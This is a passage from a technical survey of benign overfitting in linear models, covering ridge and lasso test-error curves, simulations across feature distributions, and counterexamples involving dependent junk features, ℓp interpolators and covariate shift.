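Without the correction for k and the confidence terms, the bound for this penalty is 0.57 in the non-benign design and 0.89 in the junk design. The test errors at the best penalty are 0.51 and 0.52 respectively, so the bound is loose, particularly with junk features. It is still consistent with the numerical prediction that the non-benign design is no harder than the junk design when the penalty is tuned.

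Both conditions hold for any fixed list of variances with a finite sum and any w* of finite length. Even k = 0 works, because ‖w*‖² times the total variance is a constant, which goes to zero when divided by n. Tuned ridge is therefore consistent for variances of 1/k², where the interpolator's error settles at twice the Bayes error, and for variances of e^(−k), where interpolation is catastrophic. Non-benign features make tuning necessary but do not prevent learning. When the third condition also holds, any sufficiently small penalty works, so tuning becomes optional in large samples.

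The proof shows that a good penalty exists but gives no method for finding it. The average squared noise is unknown in practice, so the analyst has to estimate the penalty, for instance by cross-validation.

### Labels that do not follow a linear model

The results so far assume that the label is a linear function of the features plus noise of constant variance. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues dropped this assumption and allowed the label to be almost any function of k linear combinations of the features and an independent random number. The function can be curved, and the size of the noise can depend on the features. The second version of the three feature designs is an example with k = 3.

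Their main tool is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of a loss function. For a prediction p, a label y and a smoothing parameter s > 0, the envelope of the squared error is the smallest value over all u of

(u − y)² + s(u − p)².

A short calculation gives s/(1 + s) × (p − y)², so smoothing only rescales the squared error. The general theorem of the paper bounds the average envelope on new data by the training error plus s times the squared length term. Write A for the training error and B for ‖w‖²τ/n, where τ is now the total variance of the part of the features that is independent of the label. Up to small corrections, dividing by s/(1 + s) gives

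test error ≤ (1 + 1/s)A + (1 + s)B.

This holds for every s. Choosing s = √(A/B) minimizes the right side, which becomes (√A + √B)², the optimistic rate.

The conclusions still hold with the Bayes error in place of σ². The ratio of the interpolator's test error to the Bayes error converges to 1 if k/n, n/R and ‖w‖²τ/n go to zero, where R is the effective rank of that independent part and w is the best linear predictor. The ridge path is flat under the same conditions. The nonlinear part of the label, which a linear model cannot capture, acts as additional noise, and the junk features absorb it with the rest of the noise. The theorem also needs a condition that prevents rare, very large errors from dominating the average.

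### The Gaussian assumption

Zhou and colleagues describe the proof's reliance on Gaussian features as a considerable limitation. The proof uses this assumption both to apply Gordon's theorem, which compares Gaussian processes, and to infer independence from a lack of correlation. A junk feature that is uncorrelated with the combinations that determine the label therefore contains no information about the label. This need not be true for other distributions. Many researchers have proved that particular non-Gaussian models behave like Gaussian ones with the same covariance matrix, but Zhou, Dai and colleagues show that this equivalence sometimes fails.

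The conditions for the minimum-norm interpolator to be consistent do not require Gaussian features, since Bartlett and colleagues had derived them for other light-tailed distributions. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) derive matching conditions using an argument closer to the norm-based one. They assume independent features with light tails and a block of equally weak features that absorb the noise. They show that the coefficient norm needed to fit a set of residuals with the weak features depends almost entirely on the sum of squared residuals. Minimizing the norm therefore amounts to ordinary least squares on the strong features.

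Their method also covers interpolators that minimise other measures of length. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) does too, and extends earlier Gaussian error bounds to features with light tails. For one common measure, the sum of absolute coefficients, the error depends strongly on the features' distribution. Koehler and colleagues had proved that the interpolator with the smallest such sum is consistent when the junk features are Gaussian and their number grows faster than exponentially in n. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian features with ones that take only two values, plus or minus the same number. With suitable noise, the excess error then grows at least in proportion to σ² log n, with a probability that does not vanish as n increases.

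## Simulations: test-error curves for three feature designs

The norm-based bound and the flatness theorem both assume Gaussian features. To see whether their predictions hold more widely, Zhou and colleagues simulated the isotropic, junk and non-benign designs in 2022 with eight kinds of random features, two rules for generating labels and two regression methods. Each of the 96 combinations has its own panel, which plots test error against penalty size.

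### The set-up

Each feature is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by the standard deviation the design prescribes. Within a panel, all features are independent and have the same kind of distribution.

| Distribution | Shape | Variation in a junk vector's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | bell curve | 2.6% |
| Uniform | all values between −1.73 and 1.73 equally likely | 1.6% |
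| Laplace | symmetric, heavier tails than a Gaussian | 4.1% |
| Rademacher | −1 or 1 with equal probability | 0% |
| Poisson | counts with mean 1, minus 1 | 3.2% |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | symmetric, heavy tails, infinite fifth moment | 5.2% |
| Weibull, shape 0.5 | skewed, long right tail | 17% |
| Log-normal | skewed, long right tail | 19% |

The last column is for the junk design, where the squared length of one observation's junk vector averages τ = 7.49. It gives the standard deviation of that squared length as a percentage of its average, calculated from each distribution's fourth moment. The junk features act most like a single ridge penalty when their vectors all have the same length.

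The labels follow either a linear model or a misspecified one:

linear: y = 1.5x₁ + ξ

misspecified: y = 1.5x₁ + |x₁| cos x₂ + x₃ξ

In both, ξ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.5. The term |x₁| cos x₂ is the curved trend, and x₃ξ is the uneven noise. The fitted models have no intercept.

### Exact test errors

With 3,000 features, many penalties and repeated runs, measuring every test error on a large new sample would be slow. Zhou and colleagues used a formula instead. If w̃ is the best linear predictor, then for any coefficient vector w

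test error = Bayes error + (w − w̃)'Σ(w − w̃).

This holds even when the true relationship is curved, because the errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with every feature. Under the linear model, w̃ is simply w*. In the misspecified version, the curved term can be correlated with features 1 and 2, so w̃ has the coefficients

1.5 + E[x₁|x₁|] × E[cos x₂] on feature 1

E|x₁| × E[x₂ cos x₂] on feature 2

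and zero on the rest, where E denotes an expected value. Each expected value involves a single random variable, so Zhou and colleagues could estimate it accurately from a very large number of draws. For symmetric distributions both additions vanish, and w̃ equals w* again. For skewed ones they do not. Evaluating the formulas for four of the distributions gives the following approximate values for the misspecified version.

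| Distribution | Best coefficient on feature 1 | Bayes error | Null error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.50 | 1.07 | 3.3 |
| Rademacher | 1.50 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| Poisson | 1.66 | 1.01 | 3.8 |
| Weibull | 2.17 | 0.85 | 5.6 |

A predictor that knew the curved trend would have an error of 0.5 in every row. The rest of the Bayes error comes from restricting the predictor to be linear. The Bayes and null errors differ so much across distributions that the heights of two misspecified curves are not comparable, and each curve has to be read against its own benchmarks.

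With Rademacher features, the linear model in the misspecified version is wrong only because it lacks an intercept. The "curved" trend is constant, since |x₁| is always 1 and cos x₂ is always 0.54. The variance of x₃ξ is also the same for every observation.

### Ridge regression

A single matrix decomposition gives the ridge regression solutions at all penalties. Each plotted point is an average over repeated runs, and the band around it shows the 95 percent confidence interval. The panels also show the norm-based bound.

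In the isotropic design, with 350 features, the error falls as the penalty decreases, reaches a minimum well above the Bayes error, and then climbs past the null error. For the linear label, the random-matrix formula gives a minimum at a penalty of about 78 and an interpolator error of 1.4 times the null error. When the label is misspecified, the interpolator's error is even larger relative to the null error. The formula predicts this if the part of the label that a linear model misses is treated as noise. For Gaussian features, this treatment raises the noise variance from 0.5 to 1.07 and the interpolator's predicted error to about 7.8, more than twice the null error of 3.3.

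In the junk design, the error falls until the model has fitted the signal, then stays essentially flat until interpolation. It still rises slightly at the interpolating end, as the formula predicts, and Zhou and colleagues expect the curve to become flatter with more junk features.

The non-benign design has the U-shaped curve of classical statistics. Its minimum is close to the Bayes error, but its error at zero penalty, where the model interpolates, is far higher. The error rises gradually as the penalty shrinks on a logarithmic scale. For the linear label with Gaussian features, the formula gives about 0.52 at a penalty of 1, 0.57 at 0.1, 0.71 at 0.01 and 1.04 at zero. A wide range of penalties therefore works well, and a search that stops at 0.1 would miss most of the increase in error.

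### How close the bounds come

For the junk and non-benign designs, Zhou and colleagues plotted the norm-based bound, (√(training error) + ‖w‖√(τ/n))², with the cut after feature 3. In the junk design, the bound stays close to the test error along the whole ridge path. At the interpolating end, a calculation with the random-matrix formula gives a bound of 0.60, compared with a test error of 0.56.

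In the non-benign design, the bound is tight only until the test error starts to rise. After that, it is far too high because of the large coefficients on very weak features. Zhou and colleagues believe the whole curve would be matched by a finer measure of complexity that considers only predictors with the same strong part and the same error as the fitted predictor, but they did not include this measure in the simulations.

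The isotropic design has no weak features to separate from the strong ones, so Zhou and colleagues used all d features in the bound and replaced ‖w‖ with the length of the part of w perpendicular to the best linear predictor. For the interpolator with a linear label, this correction lowers the bound from about 5.75 to 3.82, which equals the predicted test error. Although the corrected bound is accurate, the interpolator still predicts worse than a model that ignores the features.

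For the seven non-Gaussian distributions, these bounds are conjectures. The length term has some justification without the Gaussian assumption, because it is an upper limit on how well a linear predictor of a given length can match random plus and minus signs on average, and this limit depends only on the covariance matrix. A proof that the term enters the test error with a constant of 1 is still missing. Even for Gaussian features, the plotted curves are not strict guarantees at n = 300, because Zhou and colleagues replaced the theorem's correction factor, which tends to 1 in large samples, with a constant close to 1.

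### Shape depends on the covariance

The junk and non-benign panels differ only in the variances of the weak features, so the change from a flat curve to a U-shaped one comes entirely from those variances. Within each design, Zhou and colleagues found that neither the choice among the eight distributions nor the misspecification seemed to affect the curve's shape.

Zhou and colleagues say that the "feature distribution" does not seem to matter, by which they mean the distribution of each coordinate after scaling to variance 1. In these simulations, whether interpolation was harmless depended only on the features' variances. The phrase is easy to misread because a feature's distribution usually includes its variance, and on that reading junk and non-benign features should behave alike, which the simulations contradict. In the sense used here, Gaussian and Rademacher features have different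 distributions even when their variances are equal, while a strong feature and a junk feature in the same panel differ only in variance.

The junk design shows why the coordinate distribution has so little influence. Junk features act as a ridge penalty only if the junk vectors of different observations are nearly perpendicular. The dot products of these vectors have a standard deviation of 1.8 percent of τ under all eight distributions, because it depends only on the features' variances. The distribution does affect how much the vectors differ in length, but even for log-normal features the standard deviation of the squared length is only 19 percent of τ. This variation gives each observation a slightly different penalty, which makes little difference because any small penalty works in this design.

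Heavy tails matter more for the strong features because each acts alone, so its extreme values don't average out. Over 300 observations, the sample variance of the signal feature typically differs from the true variance by 8 percent for a Gaussian feature and 54 percent for a Weibull feature. The confidence bands in the panels are therefore wider for the heavy-tailed distributions.

Combined with uneven noise, heavy tails can also raise a whole curve without changing its shape, so comparing shapes would miss the effect. The noise is largest at the most extreme values of feature 3, and these observations have the most influence on its coefficient. By the usual large-sample formula, this coefficient adds σ²E[x₃⁴]/n to the test error, which is 0.005 for Gaussian features and about 0.15 for Weibull ones. The Weibull figure is rough, because 300 observations are too few for the formula when the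 tails are so heavy.

For some of the ridge panels, the agreement between distributions was predictable. Hastie and colleagues had proved their error formula for mixtures of independent variables that need not be Gaussian, and the formula depends on the features only through the covariance matrix. Zhou (2023) notes in *A Statistical Learning Theory for Models with High Complexity* that rigorous versions of such formulas require the variables to have a bounded twelfth moment. The Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom lacks even a finite fifth moment, so its panels go beyond the proofs. The effective-rank theorems of Bartlett and colleagues require tails about as light as a Gaussian's, so they do not cover the Student t, Laplace, Poisson, Weibull or log-normal panels. The panels with misspecified labels also go beyond these results for every distribution except the Gaussian.

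### The lasso

The other 48 panels use the lasso, which replaces the squared length in the ridge objective with the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. As its penalty goes to zero, the solution approaches the interpolator with the smallest such sum. The lasso suits the simulated signal because the best linear predictor has only one or two nonzero coefficients.

With a well-chosen penalty, the lasso comes close to the Bayes error in all three designs. It differs most from ridge regression on isotropic features, where even tuned ridge is about 0.98 above the Bayes error for the linear label. The lasso can leave out the irrelevant features, whereas ridge shrinks them together with the signal. In *Optimistic Rates*, Zhou and colleagues derive the familiar lasso rate for Gaussian features, an excess error of order σ²s log(d)/n when s coefficients are nonzero. With one nonzero coefficient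 and 350 features, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants.

Interpolation removes this advantage. In the isotropic design, the test error at the interpolating end of the lasso path is again higher than the null error. This is guaranteed for the linear label with Gaussian features, because the lower bound on the test error of interpolators exceeds the null error there.

In the junk design, the minimum-norm interpolator is nearly harmless, but the lasso's interpolator is not, because it concentrates the noise in a few hundred features. Barzilai and Shamir cite a known result that the lasso interpolator's excess error falls at the rate σ²/log(d/n) for suitable Gaussian designs. At ten features per observation, this is 0.22 before constants, compared with 0.05 for the corresponding term nσ²/d of the minimum-norm interpolator. Halving the 0.22 would take a hundred features per observation.

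The simulation also has far fewer junk features than the faster-than-exponential number in Koehler and colleagues' consistency proof, since e³⁰⁰ is about 10¹³⁰. However, the simulated interpolator did better than the bound, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that a weaker condition would be enough.

With non-benign features, the lasso's interpolator also predicts poorly, and the sum of the absolute coefficients grows much faster towards the end of the lasso path than in the junk design. Zhou and colleagues know of no theoretical result suggesting that a larger n or d would make the interpolator consistent with these features.

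The lasso bounds needed more care than the ridge bounds. The simple Gaussian version multiplies the sum of absolute coefficients by the typical size of the largest feature value in one observation. For Rademacher junk features that value is always 0.05, and the bound falls below the actual test error. Zhou and colleagues instead gave each observation a random sign, summed each feature's signed values over all 300 observations, and used the largest total. These totals behave like Gaussian variables whatever the features' distribution. For 2,997 Rademacher junk features, the largest is about 3.7 times what the simple version assumes. The corrected bound held in all the simulations and was tight enough to explain why the tuned lasso succeeded, but it was loose near interpolation.

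As with ridge regression, the coordinate distribution did not visibly change the shape of the lasso curves. This agreement is weaker evidence about interpolation in very high dimensions, because Barzilai and Shamir's counterexample with Rademacher junk features requires more than 2n2ⁿ features. For n = 300 that is about 10⁹³, so the difference could not have appeared in a panel with 3,000 features.

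### Classification

Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller set of simulations in which the label is one of two classes, coded as 1 and −1. These have 100 observations, with 120 isotropic features or 2,000 junk or non-benign ones, and only one strong feature instead of three. The probability of class 1 is

1/(1 + e^−(5x₁ + 3)).

About 71 percent of the labels are therefore 1 if the features are Gaussian, and the best possible rule would still misclassify around 9 percent of new observations.

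The fitted models are linear with an intercept, and they minimise the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × prediction)², which is zero if the prediction has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. With a vanishing penalty, the fit becomes a max-margin classifier, the counterpart of an interpolator, which has the smallest coefficients that achieve zero training loss. The same norm-based bounds apply, because smoothing the squared hinge loss only rescales it, as with the squared error. Zhou and colleagues again tried all eight distributions, penalising either the squared length of the coefficients or the sum of their absolute values.

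The results for the squared-length penalty follow the same pattern as those for ridge regression. In the isotropic design, the max-margin classifier can be worse than the null predictor. With junk features, the curve is flat once the penalty is small enough. The non-benign design again produces a U-shaped curve, but it is much narrower near its minimum than in regression, so the penalty has to be chosen more precisely. The bounds track the test loss across distributions, although the gap and the confidence bands are both wider for heavy-tailed features.

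With a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values, tuned classifiers do well in the junk and non-benign designs, but the max-margin classifier can be worse than the null predictor even with junk features. The bound is tight only until the sum of absolute coefficients begins to grow quickly. In the non-benign design, the test loss falls and rises several times as the penalty decreases, a pattern called multiple descent that earlier studies had found in related models. An analyst who stopped at the first minimum could miss a lower one. The coordinate distribution did not change these shapes either.

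All these curves measure the squared hinge loss on new data. A classifier can have a high loss and still classify most observations correctly, because the loss also penalises correct predictions that are too close to zero. The simulations therefore do not show how many additional mistakes a max-margin classifier makes in the non-benign design.

### Limits of the experiment

The comparison between junk and non-benign features is the strongest part of the design because it changes only the weak variances. For ridge regression with Gaussian features, the result also agrees with two independent lines of theory. The evidence on coordinate distributions is broad but less precise. Zhou and colleagues compare the curves by eye, without measuring how similar their shapes are, so the wide bands in the heavy-tailed panels could hide moderate differences.

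Each task has a single sample size, so the junk panels are compatible with consistency but can't establish it. An infinite list of variances 1/k^1.1 would give almost the same error at this sample size, although interpolation with that list is tempered. Similarly, the high error in the non-benign panels at n = 300 could in principle fall to the optimum with more data, and only the theory rules that out. Simulations at several sample sizes, with the number of features growing faster than n, would have tested consistency directly.

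All the covariance matrices are diagonal. This restriction loses no generality for ridge regression with Gaussian features, because rotating the features leaves the predictions unchanged and the features Gaussian. The restriction does matter for the lasso, which favours predictors that use few of the original features, and for non-Gaussian features, which are no longer independent after rotation.

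The signal is also favourably placed on the strong features, and the curved trend and uneven noise in the misspecified version involve only features 1 to 3. The simulations therefore support only a narrow claim about misspecification, that departures from linearity in a few strong features do not change the curves.

The most consequential restriction is that the features are independent in all 96 regression panels, which is rare in real data. Zhou's dissertation presents the same simulations as evidence that the norm-based theory extends to non-Gaussian features with independent coordinates, then proves that it does not extend to a fairly simple setting where the features are uncorrelated but dependent.

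## Counterexamples: changes that make junk features harmful

### Curved labels and junk of varying size

A junk feature can be uncorrelated with the strong features and still depend on them. For example, its mean might be zero whatever values the strong features take, but its variance might be larger when those values are large. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, shows that such junk features can make interpolation harmful when the label is not a linear function of the features.

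Shamir starts from a case where overfitting is benign. The data have a few strong features, with almost any distribution, and d_J Gaussian junk features, each with variance 1/d_J and independent of the strong features and the label. The label can depend on the strong features in any way that keeps certain averages finite. Overfitting is benign here because the interpolator's coefficients on the strong features converge to those of the best linear predictor, and its coefficients on the junk features stop affecting new predictions.

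In the harmful case, the variance of each junk feature is g/d_J, where g is a positive function of the strong features. The junk features are still uncorrelated with each other and with the strong features, so the covariance spectrum still has a few large values and many equal small ones.

The exact calculation for junk features explains what goes wrong. With constant junk variance, the matrix X_J X_J' approaches a multiple of the identity. Here it approaches a diagonal matrix whose ith entry is gᵢ, the value of g for observation i, so every observation has its own ridge penalty. Dividing the features and label of each observation by √gᵢ turns this back into the ordinary junk problem. Least squares on the rescaled data gives observation i a weight of 1/gᵢ, and Shamir proves that the strong coefficients converge to

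(E[x_S x_S'/g])⁻¹ E[y x_S/g],

where x_S is the vector of strong features. The best linear predictor has the same formula with g = 1.

Suppose the only strong feature, x, takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The label is −x when x is ±1 and x when x is ±2, plus noise of variance 0.5. The best linear predictor has a coefficient of 0.6. Now let the junk features' combined variance be 1 when x is ±1 and 16 when x is ±2. Interpolation then gives observations with x = ±2 a sixteenth of the weight of those with x = ±1, and the coefficient converges to −0.6, which has the wrong sign. The test error is 5.7, compared with 2.1 for the best linear predictor and 3.0 for always predicting zero.

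Any one of three changes makes the junk features in this example harmless. If the junk variance does not depend on x, all the weights are equal. If the average label is a linear function of the features, every weighting gives the same coefficients, because the same line is best for small and large observations. Adding an explicit penalty λ changes the weights to 1/(gᵢ + λ), which are nearly equal once λ is well above 16. With 10,000 observations and a penalty of 100, the coefficient is 0.55 and the test error is 2.11. So the ridge path is no longer flat, although the spectrum is benign.

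This result seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues, who proved that the interpolator is consistent for almost any label that depends on a few combinations of the features. They cite Shamir's paper as showing that benign overfitting can fail under misspecification even with a few strong features and many weak ones. But the two results make different assumptions about the features. Zhou and colleagues require all the features to be jointly Gaussian, which makes uncorrelated features independent, so the size of the junk cannot vary with the strong features. Shamir's safe case drops the Gaussian assumption for the strong features but requires independence explicitly. It also needs many more junk features, far above n³, which is 27 million for 300 observations.

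A curved label is therefore harmless by itself, and so is junk of varying size. In the log-normal simulation panels, the squared length of the junk vectors varied by 19 percent, but independently of the strong features, so the junk was not systematically larger on any part of the curve. The harmful combination is a curved label with junk whose size depends on the strong features. This is plausible in practice, for instance with an instrument whose background channels get noisier as the main reading rises. A plot of the junk vectors' lengths against the strong features would reveal this dependence, but the covariance matrix would not.

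Shamir derives from the same theorem a second kind of failure that does not require dependent junk features. An interpolator has zero training error under any sensible loss function, so the minimum-norm interpolator is the same for squared error and absolute error, and it can't be optimal for both. Suppose the label is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, and the only strong feature is a constant. The interpolator's prediction converges to the mean, 2, which minimises the squared error. Its average absolute error is 3.2, while always predicting 0 gives an average absolute error of 2.

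The same argument applies to models that pass the linear prediction through a fixed nonlinear function. Interpolating with such a model is equivalent to a least-squares fit to the inverse-transformed labels, and the noise generally biases these transformed labels.

### Interpolators that concentrate the noise

All the guarantees for junk features so far depend on choosing the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. The minimum-ℓ1 interpolator is instead the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, and it is the end point of the lasso path. Chatterji and Long (2022) prove in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* that with junk features it can converge exponentially more slowly than the minimum-Euclidean-length fit, even when the signal depends on only a few features, the case to which it seems better suited.

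An example with a single training observation shows why. Suppose the strong features leave a residual r, which m Gaussian junk features with standard deviation s can fit. The minimum-norm solution gives each junk feature a coefficient proportional to its value and adds about r²/m to the test error. The minimum-ℓ1 solution uses only the junk feature with the largest absolute value M, because that feature needs the smallest coefficient to fit the residual. This adds r²s²/M² to the test error.

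Extra junk features help the ℓ1 solution only by providing a slightly more extreme value, because the largest of m Gaussian values grows like √(2 log m). Among 3,000 Gaussian features, the largest value is typically about 3.7s, so the ℓ1 solution's added error is 7 percent of r². Among a million, the largest value is about 5s, and the added error is still 4 percent. The minimum-norm solution adds 0.03 percent with 3,000 features and 0.0001 percent with a million.

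With n observations, the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator has at most n nonzero coefficients. If it had more, the corresponding columns of the feature matrix would be linearly dependent, so one could adjust those coefficients without changing the fit, either lowering the sum of their absolute values or keeping it constant until one of them reached zero.

Chatterji and Long prove a lower bound for every interpolator with at most s nonzero coefficients, where s is at least n. For Gaussian features with a few strong directions and noise that is not too small relative to the signal, the excess error is at least a constant times

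σ²n/(s log²(3d/s)).

A sparse interpolator has to fit the noise in n labels with only s coefficients. If it uses the strong features, it distorts the signal, and if it uses the junk features, each coefficient has to be large. With s = n, the bound is of order σ²/log²(3d/n). Minimum-norm interpolation avoids this by spreading the noise thinly over many coefficients. In "Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting", Chatterji and Long compare this to the wisdom of crowds, except that the members of this crowd are all wrong in different directions.

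In one example, there are n² features in total, five of them strong, and each junk feature has variance 1/n². The minimum-norm interpolator's excess error is of order 1/n, while that of the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator is at least of order 1/log² n. Going from 300 observations to a million reduces 1/n by a factor of more than 3,000 and 1/log² n by a factor of about 6.

Koehler and colleagues' consistency proof for Gaussian junk features uses an upper bound on the error that falls like 1/log d. The lower bound confirms that the decay is logarithmic, but leaves a gap between log d and its square. Neither result rules out using the lasso with a tuned penalty, which did well in the simulations of all three designs.

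### Other measures of length

A family of interpolators lies between these two, each minimising an ℓp norm, (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p). The training algorithm partly determines p. Barzilai and Shamir note that Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, selects the interpolator with p = ∞ in various regimes, which is the one whose largest coefficient in absolute value is smallest. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, can reach the interpolator for any p between 1 and infinity.

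Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for p above 1, interpolation is benign if two ratios go to zero as n grows. With k strong features, m junk features of variance s² each, and q = p/(p − 1), the ratios are, apart from logarithms,

signal: s² m^(2/q) k^max(2/p − 1, 0) / n

noise: n / m^min(2/q, 1).

If the first ratio is large, the junk features absorb the signal, and if the second is large, the noise is too concentrated. For p = 2 the ratios are τ/n and n/m, as in the earlier theory. The other norms give quite different values for the junk design with n = 300, m = 2,997 and s = 0.05.

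| p | Signal ratio | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0025 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| ∞ | 75 | 0.10 |

These ratios differ greatly, although they leave out constants and so are not error estimates. For p = ∞, putting a small coefficient on every feature gives the same norm as putting it on only one. With coefficients of equal size and suitable signs, the 2,997 junk features together can contribute about 120 times as much to a fitted label as a typical strong feature does. The interpolator therefore uses the junk to fit the signal. To prevent this, the junk features' standard deviation would have to be well below 0.006 instead of 0.05.

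As p falls towards 1, the problem is the noise. The number of junk features has to exceed n^1.5 for p = 1.5 and n^5.5 for p = 1.1. At n = 300, these thresholds are about 5,200 and 40 trillion.

The Euclidean norm is not always the best norm to minimize. Adamczak and colleagues describe a result by Donhauser and colleagues for isotropic Gaussian features and a single nonzero coefficient. With n² features, the minimum-ℓp interpolator with p slightly above 1 has an excess error close to σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. The minimum-ℓ1 interpolator's rate is σ²/log n, and the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator loses the signal altogether. Raising p slightly above 1 spreads the noise, while minimizing the norm still favours the one relevant feature.

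That result requires Gaussian, isotropic features and a sparse signal. Adamczak and colleagues drop all three requirements and prove upper bounds for every exponent strictly between 1 and infinity, under several conditions on the features, one of which requires only that certain moments be bounded. Their proof uses the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem, which shows that, for many high-dimensional convex bodies, a random low-dimensional slice is almost a Euclidean ball. Barzilai and Shamir's argument relies on the same near-roundness, and they extend their theorem to any norm that has this property.

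### Gaussian and two-valued junk

The slice is not round for p = 1 when the junk features take only two values, s and −s. This explains Barzilai and Shamir's counterexample, in which the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator fails with these features even though it is consistent with Gaussian features of the same variance.

The example has more than 2n2ⁿ features, so with high probability every pattern of signs across the n observations appears in some junk column. The smallest sum of absolute coefficients that fits a set of residuals is then the largest absolute residual divided by s. With Gaussian junk, this smallest sum is instead proportional to the square root of the residuals' sum of squares. The strong feature is therefore fitted by approximately least squares when the junk is Gaussian, but by minimising the largest absolute residual when the junk is two-valued.

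Suppose the strong feature is 1 or −1 and has no effect on the label. Least squares averages the noise values, each multiplied by its feature's sign, so its error shrinks like σ²/n. Minimising the largest residual instead gives the midpoint between the highest and lowest of these products. This midpoint depends on only two observations, and a single outlier shifts it by half the outlier's distance beyond the other products. For a suitable light-tailed noise distribution, Barzilai and Shamir show that the excess error is at least σ² log(n)/9 with probability at least one fifth. At n = 300, this bound is 0.63σ². With Gaussian noise, the midpoint's squared error would still shrink, but only like 1/log n.

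The simulations of Zhou and colleagues suggested that the coordinate distribution hardly matters. This is true for minimum-norm interpolation with independent, light-tailed features when p is fixed above 1. For p = 2, the theorems depend on the distribution only through constants. For p = 1 the distribution can matter, though nobody has shown how much it does at ten or a hundred features per observation.

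Barzilai and Shamir also report a small experiment in which the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator does visibly worse than those for p = 2 and p = ∞. It uses 75 observations and 2,000 features, where feature j is cos(jz)/j and all the features are computed from one random number z. These features are dependent, and their variances fall like 1/j², as in the non-benign design, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether two-valued junk is worse than Gaussian junk.

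### Junk that grows at test time

Large errors in the junk coefficients are harmless only while the junk features have low variance. If that variance rises after training, the errors add proportionally more to the mean squared prediction error. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features changes but their relationship to the label stays the same.

In the junk design, the random-matrix formula divides the interpolator's excess error of 0.062 into 0.055 from the junk coefficients and 0.007 from the strong ones. If the junk variance at test time is β times its training value, the test error becomes approximately

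0.507 + 0.055β.

The junk features are still irrelevant to the label, so the Bayes error stays at 0.50 and the null error at 2.75. The next table compares three predictors, all trained on 300 observations with a combined junk variance of 7.49.

| Junk standard deviation at test time, relative to training | β | Interpolator, 3,000 features | Ridge with λ = 12, 3,000 features | Interpolator, 100,000 features |
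|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| doubled | 4 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| four times | 16 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| ten times | 100 | 6.02 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

A tenfold increase in the standard deviation gives the interpolator more than twice the error of always predicting zero. The best ridge penalty hardly improves on interpolation before the shift, but it cuts the error by a factor of five afterwards because it keeps the junk coefficients small. If the weak features might change, a flat test-error curve on data like the training data doesn't justify leaving out the penalty.

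Having more junk features also helps. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, prove this for any covariance matrix that satisfies the benign overfitting conditions, provided that the shift changes only the variances along the principal directions and not the directions themselves. If the variances of the k strong directions are multiplied by α and those of the tail by β, the noise part of the excess error is, up to constants,

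σ²(αk/n + βn/Rₖ).

It still goes to zero if β grows more slowly than Rₖ/n, the number of effective tail directions per observation. That number is about 10 in the junk design, which is consistent with the table's formula, where the junk adds 0.55 at β = 10, slightly more than the noise variance. Extra junk features do not protect against a shift in the strong directions, because the first term does not contain Rₖ.

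A shift can also reduce the error, and the total variance doesn't reliably predict whether it will. Suppose that in the junk design the strong variances triple and the junk variances fall by 30 percent. The total variance rises from 10.5 to 14.2, but the excess error falls slightly, because most of it came from the junk features. With far more junk features, their contribution to the error would be negligible and the same shift would increase the error. Mallinar and colleagues call the first situation mild overparameterisation and the second severe. In their simulation with 60 observations and 10 strong directions, the helpful shifts become harmful and the harmful ones become helpful as the number of features grows.

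They also tested linear interpolators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, reduced to two classes. Blurring the test images lowered the variance in the weak directions and improved accuracy over the unaltered images, while adding pixel noise raised that variance and reduced accuracy. When they applied both filters, the result depended on training set size. With 500 training images, far fewer than the number of pixel values per image, the altered test images were still easier to classify than the unaltered ones. With 2,000, the added noise in the weak directions hurt accuracy.

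These are classification errors on data that violate the theorem's assumptions, so they support only the predicted directions of change. Neural networks trained on synthetic data followed the same pattern when they had more inputs than observations, but not when they had fewer, regardless of network width.

### Combining two sets of features

An analyst may want to combine two sets of measurements on the same patients, each safe to interpolate by itself. If the sets are correlated, the joint spectrum is not just the two lists of variances combined. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, study when the combination stays safe for Gaussian features where the second set is a linear function of the first plus an independent part.

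Their main result is a guarantee that depends only on the covariance matrices. They call a spectrum certified if it satisfies the effective-rank conditions of Bartlett and colleagues, meaning that r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all go to zero. If both sets of features have certified spectra, so does their combination, whatever the correlation between the sets. Interpolation on the combined features is then benign if the coefficient vector and noise are bounded in size.

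Two inequalities make this plausible. The variance of a sum is at most twice the sum of the variances, so correlation between the sets can at most double the variance along any direction. The tail of the combined spectrum, after any cut-off, also has at least as much total variance as the tail of either set. Combining the sets therefore can't concentrate the tail variance in a few directions if neither set did so before.

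No similar rule holds when either set is uncertified. Combining a certified set with an uncertified one may or may not produce a certified set, and two uncertified sets can produce a certified one. In one such pair, the first set has a strong feature but too few junk features of similar size, and the second contains only junk features, which make up the shortage.

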